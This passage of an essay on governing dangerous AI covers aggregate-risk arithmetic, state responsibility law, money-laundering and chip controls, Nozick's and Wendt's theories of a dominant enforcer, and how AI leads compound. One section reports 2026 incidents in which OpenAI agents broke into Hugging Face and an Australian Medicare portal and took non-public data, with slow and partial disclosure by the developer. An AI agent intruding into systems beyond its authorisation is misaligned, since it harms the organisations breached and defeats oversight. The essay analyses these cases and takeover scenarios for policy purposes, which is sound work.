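Treaties, diplomacy and deterrence act on states, but private firms build most frontier AI, and individuals may be able to misuse it. When two governments agree on a limit, each promises to control its own firms and citizens. A government can halt a training run only if it knows about the run and has power over the people in charge of it. A case against a single controller that relies on such promises therefore still depends on nearly two hundred sovereigns, each able to enforce limits within its own territory. Some governments can't do this. Somalia's, for example, has not controlled all of its territory since 1991.

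### Why the number of actors matters

If *n* actors each independently have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Ten developers at 0.1 per cent each create a yearly risk of about 1 per cent. Ten thousand people with copies of a dangerous model would create a yearly risk of about 63 per cent, even if each were ten times safer, at 0.01 per cent. Each person's risk would have to fall to one in a million to bring the total back to 1 per cent.

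Police can lower the total risk by stopping attempts. If every state stopped 99 attempts in 100, the 63 per cent would become 1 per cent. But if 500 of the ten thousand people lived in countries that stopped nobody, the total would be nearly 6 per cent, and those 500 would account for more than four-fifths of it.

States prevent most crimes by threatening punishment, but this does little to deter people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even if it killed them. Concern for reputation does not restrain them either, because they expect no later dealings with anyone.

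The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came close to this type. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people, partly to disrupt an expected police raid. The threat of arrest seems to have hastened the attack. Although the sect had money and trained scientists, its repeated earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. Technical difficulty had protected Tokyo better than fear of the law did, and expert help from an AI system could remove some of that difficulty.

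But such attackers have usually needed help from other people. A firm that sells laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA has customers and a licence to lose, so a state can deter the supplier even where it can't deter the buyer. This protection shrinks if AI lets an attacker manage with fewer suppliers and accomplices.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post replying to Bostrom, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or any similar harm. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. By one index, rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also thinks it unwise to design policy around extreme and unlikely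 cases. He wants people to look for unfamiliar drawbacks of stronger government as well as the unfamiliar benefits that Bostrom found.

If Hanson is right, *p* may be tiny. If it were one in a billion per person, ten thousand people would create a yearly risk of 0.001 per cent, which would hardly justify watching everyone. But the historical figures are a poor guide to AI, because an AI system might do the work of the support team. One reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, someone who copies a model does not pay for its training.

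### When a state must answer for private conduct

International lawyers have rules for deciding when one state must answer to another for harm that private people did. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts at the United Nations, set out most of them in 2001. A claim goes through three steps:

1. **Attribution.** A state is responsible for what its officials do, for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private acts that it later adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not at first treat the seizure as Iran's act. It became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities kept the hostages.
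2. **Due diligence.** A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent private harm. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned ships. This duty requires reasonable effort, not success, and depends on what the state knew or should have known and what it was able to do.
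3. **Consequences.** The state at fault must end the wrong and make reparation. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations under a trade agreement, but may not use force. A court can hear the case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Albania did not settle Britain's claim until the 1990s.

Governments can use these rules to regulate a private business, even with no authority above them. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington state. The Canadian and American governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible, limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them.

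The Trail smelter polluted slowly and visibly, and Canada agreed to arbitration. An American firm's training run counts as the conduct of the United States only if the government directs it. Otherwise, a foreign state would have to show that US officials knew or should have known of the danger and did too little about it. Because the test includes what officials should have known, a government cannot escape responsibility just by refusing to look. But reparation comes after the harm, and after a catastrophe there may be no one left to pay or collect it.

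States can reduce the uncertainty about what due diligence requires by agreeing in advance on the laws that each must have. The UN Security Council imposed requirements of this kind in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, a few months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was exposed. His private network had sold nuclear equipment to several countries. The resolution forbids states to help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by such groups to obtain them, and to control the relevant materials through record-keeping, physical protection, border checks and export licences.

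A committee gathers reports from governments and matches those that need help with those that offer it, but it can't punish anyone. All but about ten of the UN's 193 members have filed at least one report. Filing a report is much easier than training customs officers, and the resolution leaves each state to decide which measures are "appropriate" and "effective".

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires states to ban terrorists from making or acquiring biological weapons, whether or not AI helped design them. It does not require states to control AI models or chips. A similar resolution for dangerous AI could bind even countries that would never have signed a treaty. But because the United States and China have vetoes, it would probably demand more from countries without frontier developers than from those two, which have most of the developers.

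### How lax states come under pressure

A state that neglects its duties can become a haven for firms and people its neighbours have driven out. The most elaborate attempt to prevent this is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to combat money laundering. It now has 40 members, and some 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. Teams from other countries inspect each country's laws and practice. The Task Force puts those with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and a few, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list".

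The grey list works mainly through banks, which treat customers from a listed country as riskier and so ask more questions, charge more or stop dealing with them. In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that a listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national output. Governments therefore work hard to get off the list. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier.

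The Task Force has been far better at getting governments to pass laws than at stopping what the laws forbid. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about 1.6 trillion dollars in 2009, or 2.7 per cent of world output, and that authorities seized perhaps 0.2 per cent of it. These figures are old and rough, and nobody knows how much laundering the rules deterred. Stopping a little laundering is worthwhile because the harm from dirty money builds up over time, but stopping 0.2 per cent of attempts to release a pathogen would be almost useless.

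Powerful countries have also escaped the pressure. A Task Force review in 2016 gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to find out who owns anonymous companies, yet it has never been on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies disclose their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A task force for AI could threaten lax countries with the loss of chips and cloud computing, which might work on a small state that hosted a reckless laboratory. It would have much less power over the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

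Sometimes a state wants to control its territory but can't. In 2008, with the consent of Somalia's weak government, the Security Council let foreign navies chase pirates into Somali waters. Warships patrolled the shipping lanes, and shipowners hired armed guards. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013. Hijackings began again in late 2023. Outsiders can thus make up for a failed state for a while, at considerable expense, when the threat is pirates in boats, but it would be much harder to find someone using dangerous AI on a laptop.

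### Copied models and scarce chips

The number of people states have to control depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user can run such a model privately and train away its safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open models matched the best closed ones 5 to 22 months later, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average delay at about three months on a broader index. It also estimated that year that models small enough to run on a single home graphics card match frontier performance within about a year. The true delay may be longer, because some open models may do better on tests than in practice.

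On these estimates, a capability that only a few firms have today could be available to many thousands of people within a year or so, unless the developers of open models withhold it. Because nobody can recall a model after publication, a state that wants to keep a dangerous one out of general circulation has to act before its release and persuade the governments of countries with other open-weight developers to do the same.

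Chips are the best remaining means of control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power, measure it and deny it to particular users, and that very few companies supply it. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Without a mandate from any world government, the United States uses this concentration to reach beyond its borders by claiming authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

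Smugglers evade chip controls, however. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 160 in four years, so a regulator would have to keep track of much smaller buyers.

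Chip controls could still limit how much someone can do with a copied model, because running hundreds of capable agents at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, takes far more hardware than most people own.

### What happened when agents escaped in 2026

Two of the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, at Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, were fairly low-stakes tests of whether governments learn of such events and can act on them.

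Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself, contained it within days and reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reports that OpenAI realized its own agent was responsible only after reading about the attack, and that the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day. Its spokeswoman said Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

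In September an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, and acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

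The Australian case began when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The timeline below follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails the government released to parliament. It relies on press reports for the later announcements.

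| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |
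| 19 September | 92 | Word has reached the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute |
| 23 September | 96 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 10 November | 144 | The government announces new rules |

The victim in this case detected nothing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to search its old records. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before reporting it, and had since learned to report sooner, even with partial information.

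Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* says that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. A government would need similar resources to check such records without the company's help.

Australia directed its response at OpenAI rather than at the US government. A due diligence claim against the United States would have been hard to prove, because American officials could hardly have known in June about a breach that OpenAI's own security team had not yet noticed. A second breach of the same kind would be harder to excuse, because the risk is now widely known.

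The government instead accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator and penalties for firms that refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* adds that firms will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. One recommendation, a "failure to prevent" offence, would apply the idea of due diligence to companies. A developer could be guilty if its model did harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

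These rules do not exist yet, and the government expects to introduce its bill in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australian police said they had opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI eventually cooperated. It apologized publicly on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*), and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. A developer with less to lose in Australia might not have sent an email at all. The 83-day delay did little damage when the agent had taken health statistics, but the same delay would be disastrous if an agent had helped someone release a pathogen.

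### Whether states will keep the upper hand

An order made of many sovereigns also requires governments to stay stronger than the firms they govern. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier question whether governments will. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for its citizens and a state too weak to keep order. AI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. A government might use AI to watch and control everyone, becoming what the paper calls a despotic Leviathan, or firms and private groups with very capable AI might become ungovernable, leaving an absent Leviathan.

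Hammond described the second path in a 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. His small-scale example is New York's taxi trade, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to about 10 per cent in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber. Oversight moved from a public commission to competing private platforms, and he imagines the same happening to much of government. In his scenario, AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, tax audits collapse, and people buy their security from private firms. Eventually the owners of networks and data centres decide who may deploy new AI systems, and when a group of engineers prepares to switch on a superintelligence, nobody can stop them.

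Hammond calls this informed speculation about what happens if American government barely adapts. His own example suggests governments can recover, since New York capped the number of app-based cars in 2018 and later set minimum pay for their drivers. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, also doubt that technology companies will replace states. They expect the two to become entangled, as governments try to control AI while relying on private AI for their own work.

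Australia's position in 2026 looks like this entanglement. It is preparing to punish AI companies while encouraging them to train models in the country, partly in the hope that this will give officials more access and influence. Hammond's worry also has some support. OpenAI chose the independent reviewers who studied its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, a kind of limit that airlines do not set for crash investigators.

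### The case for relying on progress

Making states stronger has its own dangers, as Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and progress, argues against Bostrom. A world government that watched everyone would have to keep power for centuries, so it would have reason to crush dissent and build the most dangerous weapons for itself. Whoever captured it would control everything. It might also fail to solve problems it had the power to solve, just as many governments today subsidize fuel when they could tax pollution.

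These arguments count more heavily against one world government than against many separate ones, because if one state becomes a tyranny, people can still flee to others. Another of Tabarrok's points, that bans tend to stop careful actors first, applies to both. If governments outlawed a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers, for example, General Electric would obey and North Korea would not. A ban can also delay the invention that would have removed the danger.

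Tabarrok therefore prefers to speed up technological progress broadly. He supposes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, as a virus has a vaccine, and that trouble comes when the danger arrives first. Drawing many balls from Bostrom's urn at once improves the chance of getting the danger and its antidote together, and drawing faster shortens any period of exposure before the antidote arrives.

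The first effect is small in a simple version of his model. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which one is a danger and one is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50 per cent chance of drawing the antidote before the danger. If they draw ten at a time, the chance of drawing it before the danger or with it is about 55 per cent.

Faster research helps more, because it can shorten the time during which a danger has no antidote. If the chance of disaster during that time is 10 per cent a year, the total chance is 65 per cent over ten years and 41 per cent over five. But an antidote protects nobody until people have made and distributed it, and faster research may not speed up those steps. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely tested vaccine almost eleven months later. Billions of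 people then had to wait for doses. Faster AI research could also make each year more dangerous, which would cancel some of the gain.

### Defences that need no enforcer

One part of Tabarrok's argument holds despite these doubts. A good defence works against an attacker whatever he wants and whichever state failed to catch him. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the formula for many actors becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a defence that defeats 99 attempts in 100 lowers the risk exactly as much as police who stop 99 in 100. Defences against an engineered virus might include better ventilation, stocks of protective masks, and lamps that kill germs in the air, none of which requires their owners to watch anyone.

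For computer networks, the balance between attack and defence may shift as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that extra effort on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *a*. The attacker can use the flaws he finds and the defender misses, which number 100*a*(1 − *a*) on average. That number is 9 when *a* is 0.1, rises to 25 when *a* is 0.5, and falls to about 1 when *a* is 0.99.

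Even in the last case, the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one way in, and may need only one. The defender also has to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned that AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026).

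AI already helps defenders. In October 2026 security researchers used it to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australian agencies took several government websites offline for repairs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from an open-weight model from China. States considering restrictions on open models would have to weigh such uses against the danger of giving attackers the same tools.

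Defences work without anyone enforcing rules on attackers, but somebody has to pay for them. Kwon advised Australian organizations to spend more on protecting their websites from AI agents, which moves part of the cost from the firms that create the risk to those exposed to it. A hospital or a poor country may not be able to afford such protection. Cleaning the air in a school also protects families who never enter the building, so the school has too little reason to pay for it, and governments may have to subsidize it or set building standards.

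Defence is least dependable against an AI system far more capable than the people and tools guarding against it. Such a system might find weaknesses nobody had thought to look for, and defenders would have practised only against weaker systems. A government that expected this would have to prevent the system's release, which again requires knowing what developers within its borders are building.

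## How a dominant enforcer can emerge from anarchy

Order without a ruler might work for decades and still turn into unplanned rule by one body. If everyone gradually comes to depend on the strongest government or developer for protection, the mechanisms that restrain rivals today would only delay that outcome.

The best-known argument that a dominant enforcer would emerge from anarchy is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was answering anarchists who held that any state must violate people's rights. He tried to show that a minimal state, limited to protecting people from force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts, could grow out of anarchy through choices that each person had a right to make.

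### From protection firms to a state

Nozick starts from John Locke's picture of life without government, in which most people mean to respect one another's rights but each judges his own case. Victims overestimate the harm they have suffered and take too much in revenge. Feuds are hard to end because neither side can be sure that the other has finished retaliating.

People might therefore form mutual-protection associations, whose members all come when any one of them calls for help. Members would soon tire of always being on call, even for the paranoid or quarrelsome. If an association ignored quarrels among its members, it would break up into factions, and aggressors would join every association they could to escape punishment. So it would need a way to decide who was in the right. Most people would rather pay specialists to do all this, so firms would begin to sell protection.

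Sooner or later one firm will try to punish a man whom another firm believes innocent and has promised to defend. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One firm regularly wins such fights, and the loser's clients switch to it.
- Each firm wins near its own base, so clients move or switch until the firms have divided the land between them.
- The firms are evenly matched, and to avoid endless fighting they agree to accept the rulings of a common court.

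In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of justice. Essential Scholars (2023) argues more simply that if firms always agreed, they would probably merge to save money, and if they often fought, one would win or they would merge to stop the losses.

Most markets do not end in monopoly, but Nozick thinks protection is unusual because its value depends on how strong the protector is compared with its rivals. A loaf of bread is just as filling whatever the neighbours eat, but the second-best protector is worth little to a client whose neighbours have hired the best, and worth less with every neighbour who does. As clients leave, the firm weakens and more of them leave, until one dominant protective agency remains.

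The dominant protection agency is not yet a state, because some people still enforce their own rights. Nozick argues that the agency may stop these independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods. Such methods put innocent people at risk, and playing Russian roulette on someone wrongs them even if the gun does not fire. Everyone has the same right to resist unreliable justice, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce that right against everyone. It can therefore promise its clients that "only those procedures we deem appropriate will be used on our customers". No rival can match that promise, so the agency has a monopoly in practice without any special legal right.

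The ban leaves independents unable to deter the agency's clients from wronging them, so Nozick holds that the clients owe them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them too, at least against the agency's own clients. Nozick says the clients need not pay the whole cost, just as people who forbid an epileptic to drive owe him only the amount by which his taxi fares exceed what a car would have cost him. Once the agency protects nearly everyone in its territory and decides who may use force there, it is a minimal state.

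### A prediction and a justification

Nozick predicts that a single protector will come to dominate, and he separately claims that it could do so without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the justification fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, a monopoly could emerge, since firms can come to dominate people by violating their rights.

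For dangerous AI, the prediction matters more. The moral claim bears on whether other people would have reason to accept the winner.

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, attacked both claims in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977). He pointed out that Nozick names no state that arose in this way, and held that every state with known origins began in violence and conquest. This is a serious objection to the justification, but it gives anarchists little reason to doubt the prediction, because conquest can also produce a monopoly from anarchy.

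Rothbard disputed the prediction. He argued that protection firms would seldom fight, because battles are expensive and frighten away clients, and that they would name arbitrators in advance. Nozick counts such agreements as a single legal system, but Rothbard replied that two parties in a dispute need only one outsider to settle it, not a supreme court over everybody. He noted that the United States already had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators. He also cited the medieval fairs of Champagne, where courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for business, and Ireland before the English conquest, where he says rival jurists and protectors coexisted for a thousand years.

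His examples are weaker than they look, because American arbitrators are backed by courts that can seize a loser's property, and the counts of Champagne policed their fairs. The examples show that judging disputes need not be a monopoly, but not whether enforcing the judgments must become one.

Roy Childs, another anarchist, argued in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977) that Nozick's process could run backwards. In his scenario, a new firm copies the minimal state's procedures. The state may ban only unreliable methods, so it has no ground for banning this firm. Clients move to it, other firms follow, and the state shrinks to one protector among several. Cofone (2013) replies in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo* that security is a public good. A patrol that scares off robbers also protects neighbours who have not paid for it, so competing firms would provide too little security.

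Childs makes a good argument about what a state that followed Nozick's rules would have to allow. The argument is less convincing as a forecast, because a dominant agency decides for itself whether a competitor's methods are reliable and has a strong incentive to find fault with them.

### Whether protectors would collude

The economist David Friedman thought the outcome would depend on how large a protection firm has to be to work efficiently. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), he conceded that two or three firms covering the whole United States might conspire to become a government. But he argued that if there were 10,000 firms, the clients of any that tried would switch to another. He guessed that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to three, because police forces seem to work best at a fairly small scale. The Ostroms' research on American police departments gives him some support.

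The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that even having many firms might not prevent a dominant enforcer from emerging. To settle disputes peacefully, the firms need a network of agreements that lets them punish any firm that ignores its rulings. They could use the same network to punish a firm for charging less or refusing to join a cartel. Firms that cannot cooperate well enough to collude may also be unable to keep the peace.

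Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham replied in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003) that Cowen had treated two kinds of cooperation as one. A bank wants its cards to work in other banks' machines, so it adopts the common standard without being threatened. A bank that has agreed to fix prices, however, gains by secretly undercutting the others. They argued that arbitration is like the common standard, because a firm that refuses it ends up in costly fights. A network could therefore keep the peace and still be unable to hold a cartel together.

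A simple model of price-fixing shows why numbers matter. Suppose *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one round, after which competition reduces everybody's profit to nothing. With the discount factor *d* used earlier for repeated games, the cartel holds if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three firms can collude if *d* is at least about 0.67. Ten need 0.9, and 10,000 need 0.9999, which is hardly possible.

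Unlike banks, however, armed firms can send soldiers to a competitor that cuts its prices, which makes Caplan and Stringham's comparison less reassuring for protection than for banking. They could fairly reply that each member of the cartel would rather leave the fighting to the others, which is a good answer if there are thousands of firms but not if there are three.

### The Icelandic test

Both sides cite medieval Iceland more than any other case. From 930 it had a national assembly, a code of law and courts, but no king, army or police. A man who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself. If the loser refused to pay, the court could declare him an outlaw, whom anyone could legally kill. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to a stronger man, who then kept some or all of the payment.

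Protection came from about forty chieftaincies, which their owners could sell. A farmer chose his chieftain and could switch to another, much as Nozick's clients can change firms.

The system lasted more than three centuries, but power became concentrated well before it ended. By the early thirteenth century, about half a dozen families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, and their followers were fighting a civil war. King Haakon of Norway recruited several of the leading men into his service. The Icelanders began submitting to him in 1262, partly because they hoped for peace.

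Friedman finds the mildness of the collapse more striking than the collapse itself. In a 1979 study, he estimated that the rate of killing in the last fifty violent years was roughly the murder rate of the United States when he wrote. The philosopher Roderick Long blames the concentration of power on a church tithe introduced in the 1090s. Chieftains who owned churches received part of the tithe, and this income did not shrink when followers left them. The law also fixed the number of chieftaincies, so a dissatisfied farmer could not turn to a new one.

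Iceland fits Nozick's prediction only in part. Chieftaincies fell into fewer hands, but it was a foreign king, not an Icelandic family, who gained the monopoly on force. The process also took about ten generations, which suggests that anarchy can tend towards a dominant enforcer without this mattering much to most of the people who live under it. Power became concentrated once newcomers could not enter and chieftains had an income that did not depend on keeping followers. Both conditions may come to hold in frontier AI.

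### Wendt's world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) makes the bolder prediction that states will come under a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He guesses that this will take another 100 to 200 years. Countries might still keep their own armies, local government and culture, as long as a common authority could make binding decisions about the use of force.

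One cause, according to Wendt, is that war threatens to do more damage over time, as states with no one to protect them look for better weapons and their rivals copy them. He does not think fear of war is enough, because nuclear deterrence can make a standoff bearable, and a state that submitted before the others did would be exposed. His other cause is what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People and nations want others to accept that they have rights, and some will risk their lives for it.

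Together, Wendt argues, these pressures move states through five stages:

1. A system of states, which treat one another as enemies.
2. A society of states, which accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. A world society, whose members give up war and recognize one another's citizens.
4. Collective security, in which they also defend one another.
5. A world state.

Wendt argues that every stage but the last is unstable. Under collective security, for example, a member can still leave and rearm. Empires built by conquest are unstable too, because subjects they refuse to recognize eventually try to break away. The great powers have the least reason to give up their sovereignty, but he expects that to change as weaker states and groups obtain weapons that can hurt them.

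As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But the number has risen recently, with United Nations membership growing from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. Wendt answers that people must win recognition as nations before they will join something larger. That may be so, but if both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

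In the main published reply, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects that the theory neglects human agency while relying on it. People have to struggle, bargain and learn for a world state to appear, yet Wendt says it will appear whatever they choose. Wendt accepts that people can choose the route and the speed, and that they may slide backwards for a time. In their later exchange (Shannon and Wendt, 2005), he adds that thinking about where the system is heading shows people how their own actions help or hinder it.

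For dangerous AI, the main problem is timing. Wendt expects painful shared memories, perhaps of a regional nuclear war, to push states towards union. But nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, and a decisive lead in AI could let one actor conquer the others long before the five stages were complete.

### Nozick's argument applied to AI

Nozick's claim that protection is a relative good seems to fit AI well. A hospital's defences against hacking are good enough only if they match the AI systems that might attack it, so hospitals, banks and governments would want whoever has the strongest models to protect them.

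Economies of scale help the leader too. A developer pays for a training run once and can then sell the model to any number of customers, whose fees help pay for a larger run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about eightyfold in five years, and fewer firms can afford to compete.

The leader might then do what Nozick's agency does to independents. It could declare a rival's training methods unsafe, perhaps correctly, and stop the rival through sabotage or by persuading a government to act. It could then compensate the rival with access to its own model. The result would be the "AI Leviathan" that some writers propose to build on purpose.

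But developers, unlike Nozick's firms, have governments above them. The dominant agency would therefore more likely be a government using a developer's systems, or the two together. The United States already gives allies military protection in return for some control over what they do. Allies could similarly rely on American models for defence and, in return, accept American rules about which models they may build.

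### When a lead compounds

AI speeding up AI research is the step with no counterpart in Nozick. In a January 2026 blog post, the AI researcher Beren compares futures in which one AI system dominates with futures in which several of roughly equal power coexist. For one system to dominate, Beren argues, it must be able to double its own capability in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor.

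If a leader and a follower both double their capability in time *T*, and the leader is ahead by time *L*, the leader is 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, the ratio is about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, 8 if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 if it doubles every week.

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows only if more capable systems improve proportionally faster, and it shrinks if returns diminish. For example, if capability rises with the square of the time since a project began, a leader with a three-month head start is 56 per cent more capable than the follower after the follower's first year, but only 10 per cent more capable after its fifth.

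Rivals can also combine, as states have done against a leading power. If their strengths add up, two of them can beat a leader 1.4 times as strong as each, but it would take nine to beat one that is 8 times as strong. Beren expects coalitions to stop most would-be winners, with rivals uniting like players of strategy games against whoever is ahead. However, those players can see the scores, while a government may not know how far ahead a rival's best system is.

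A rival can also resist with less power than it would need to dominate. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, cites the early American lead in nuclear weapons, which never gave the United States control of the world. That lead lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The example is less reassuring than Wu suggests, because Bertrand Russell and others urged Washington to use its lead, and the outcome depended partly on American leaders' decision not to.

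### How long leads last

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that leads are short. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that, in a ranking based on users' votes, the best model's lead over the tenth best fell from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in about a year, and the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent. Later in 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months.

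OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work for weeks in the summer of 2026. They probably would not have done so if they had believed that a few weeks' delay would give a competitor permanent control.

The next table sets out what would favour each outcome. Its last column is a judgement.

| | Favours one enforcer | Favours several | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of leads | A year or more | Weeks or months | Mostly months, for released models |
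| Speed of improvement | Many doublings within one lead | One new model takes as long as the lead lasts | Beren put training a successor at three to six months |
| Returns to research | Each advance makes the next easier | Each advance makes the next harder | Indirect; Beren thinks returns are diminishing |
| Cost of competing | Only one project can pay | Several can pay | Rising, but several still pay |
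| Attack and defence | The leader can quickly disable its rivals | Rivals can protect themselves | AI agents have broken into companies, but no developer is known to have disabled another |
| Coalitions | Rivals distrust one another too much to combine | Rivals unite against the leader | The United States and China are gathering rival groups, and some states deal with both |

On balance, this points to a few strong developers rather than one. But figures for released models can miss a long lead held by a company that keeps its best system private. The short leads also date from years when people still directed most AI research. If AI took over that work and improved much faster, a three-month lead could become decisive with little warning.

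A small group of developers would still carry a danger of monopoly, because it is much closer to Friedman's three firms than to his 10,000. Cowen's worry applies here, since developers that can agree on safety tests and act together against a reckless newcomer could also use the tests to keep out a careful one. Governments can prevent this if they, rather than the developers, decide who has passed.

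### A designed enforcer or an accidental one

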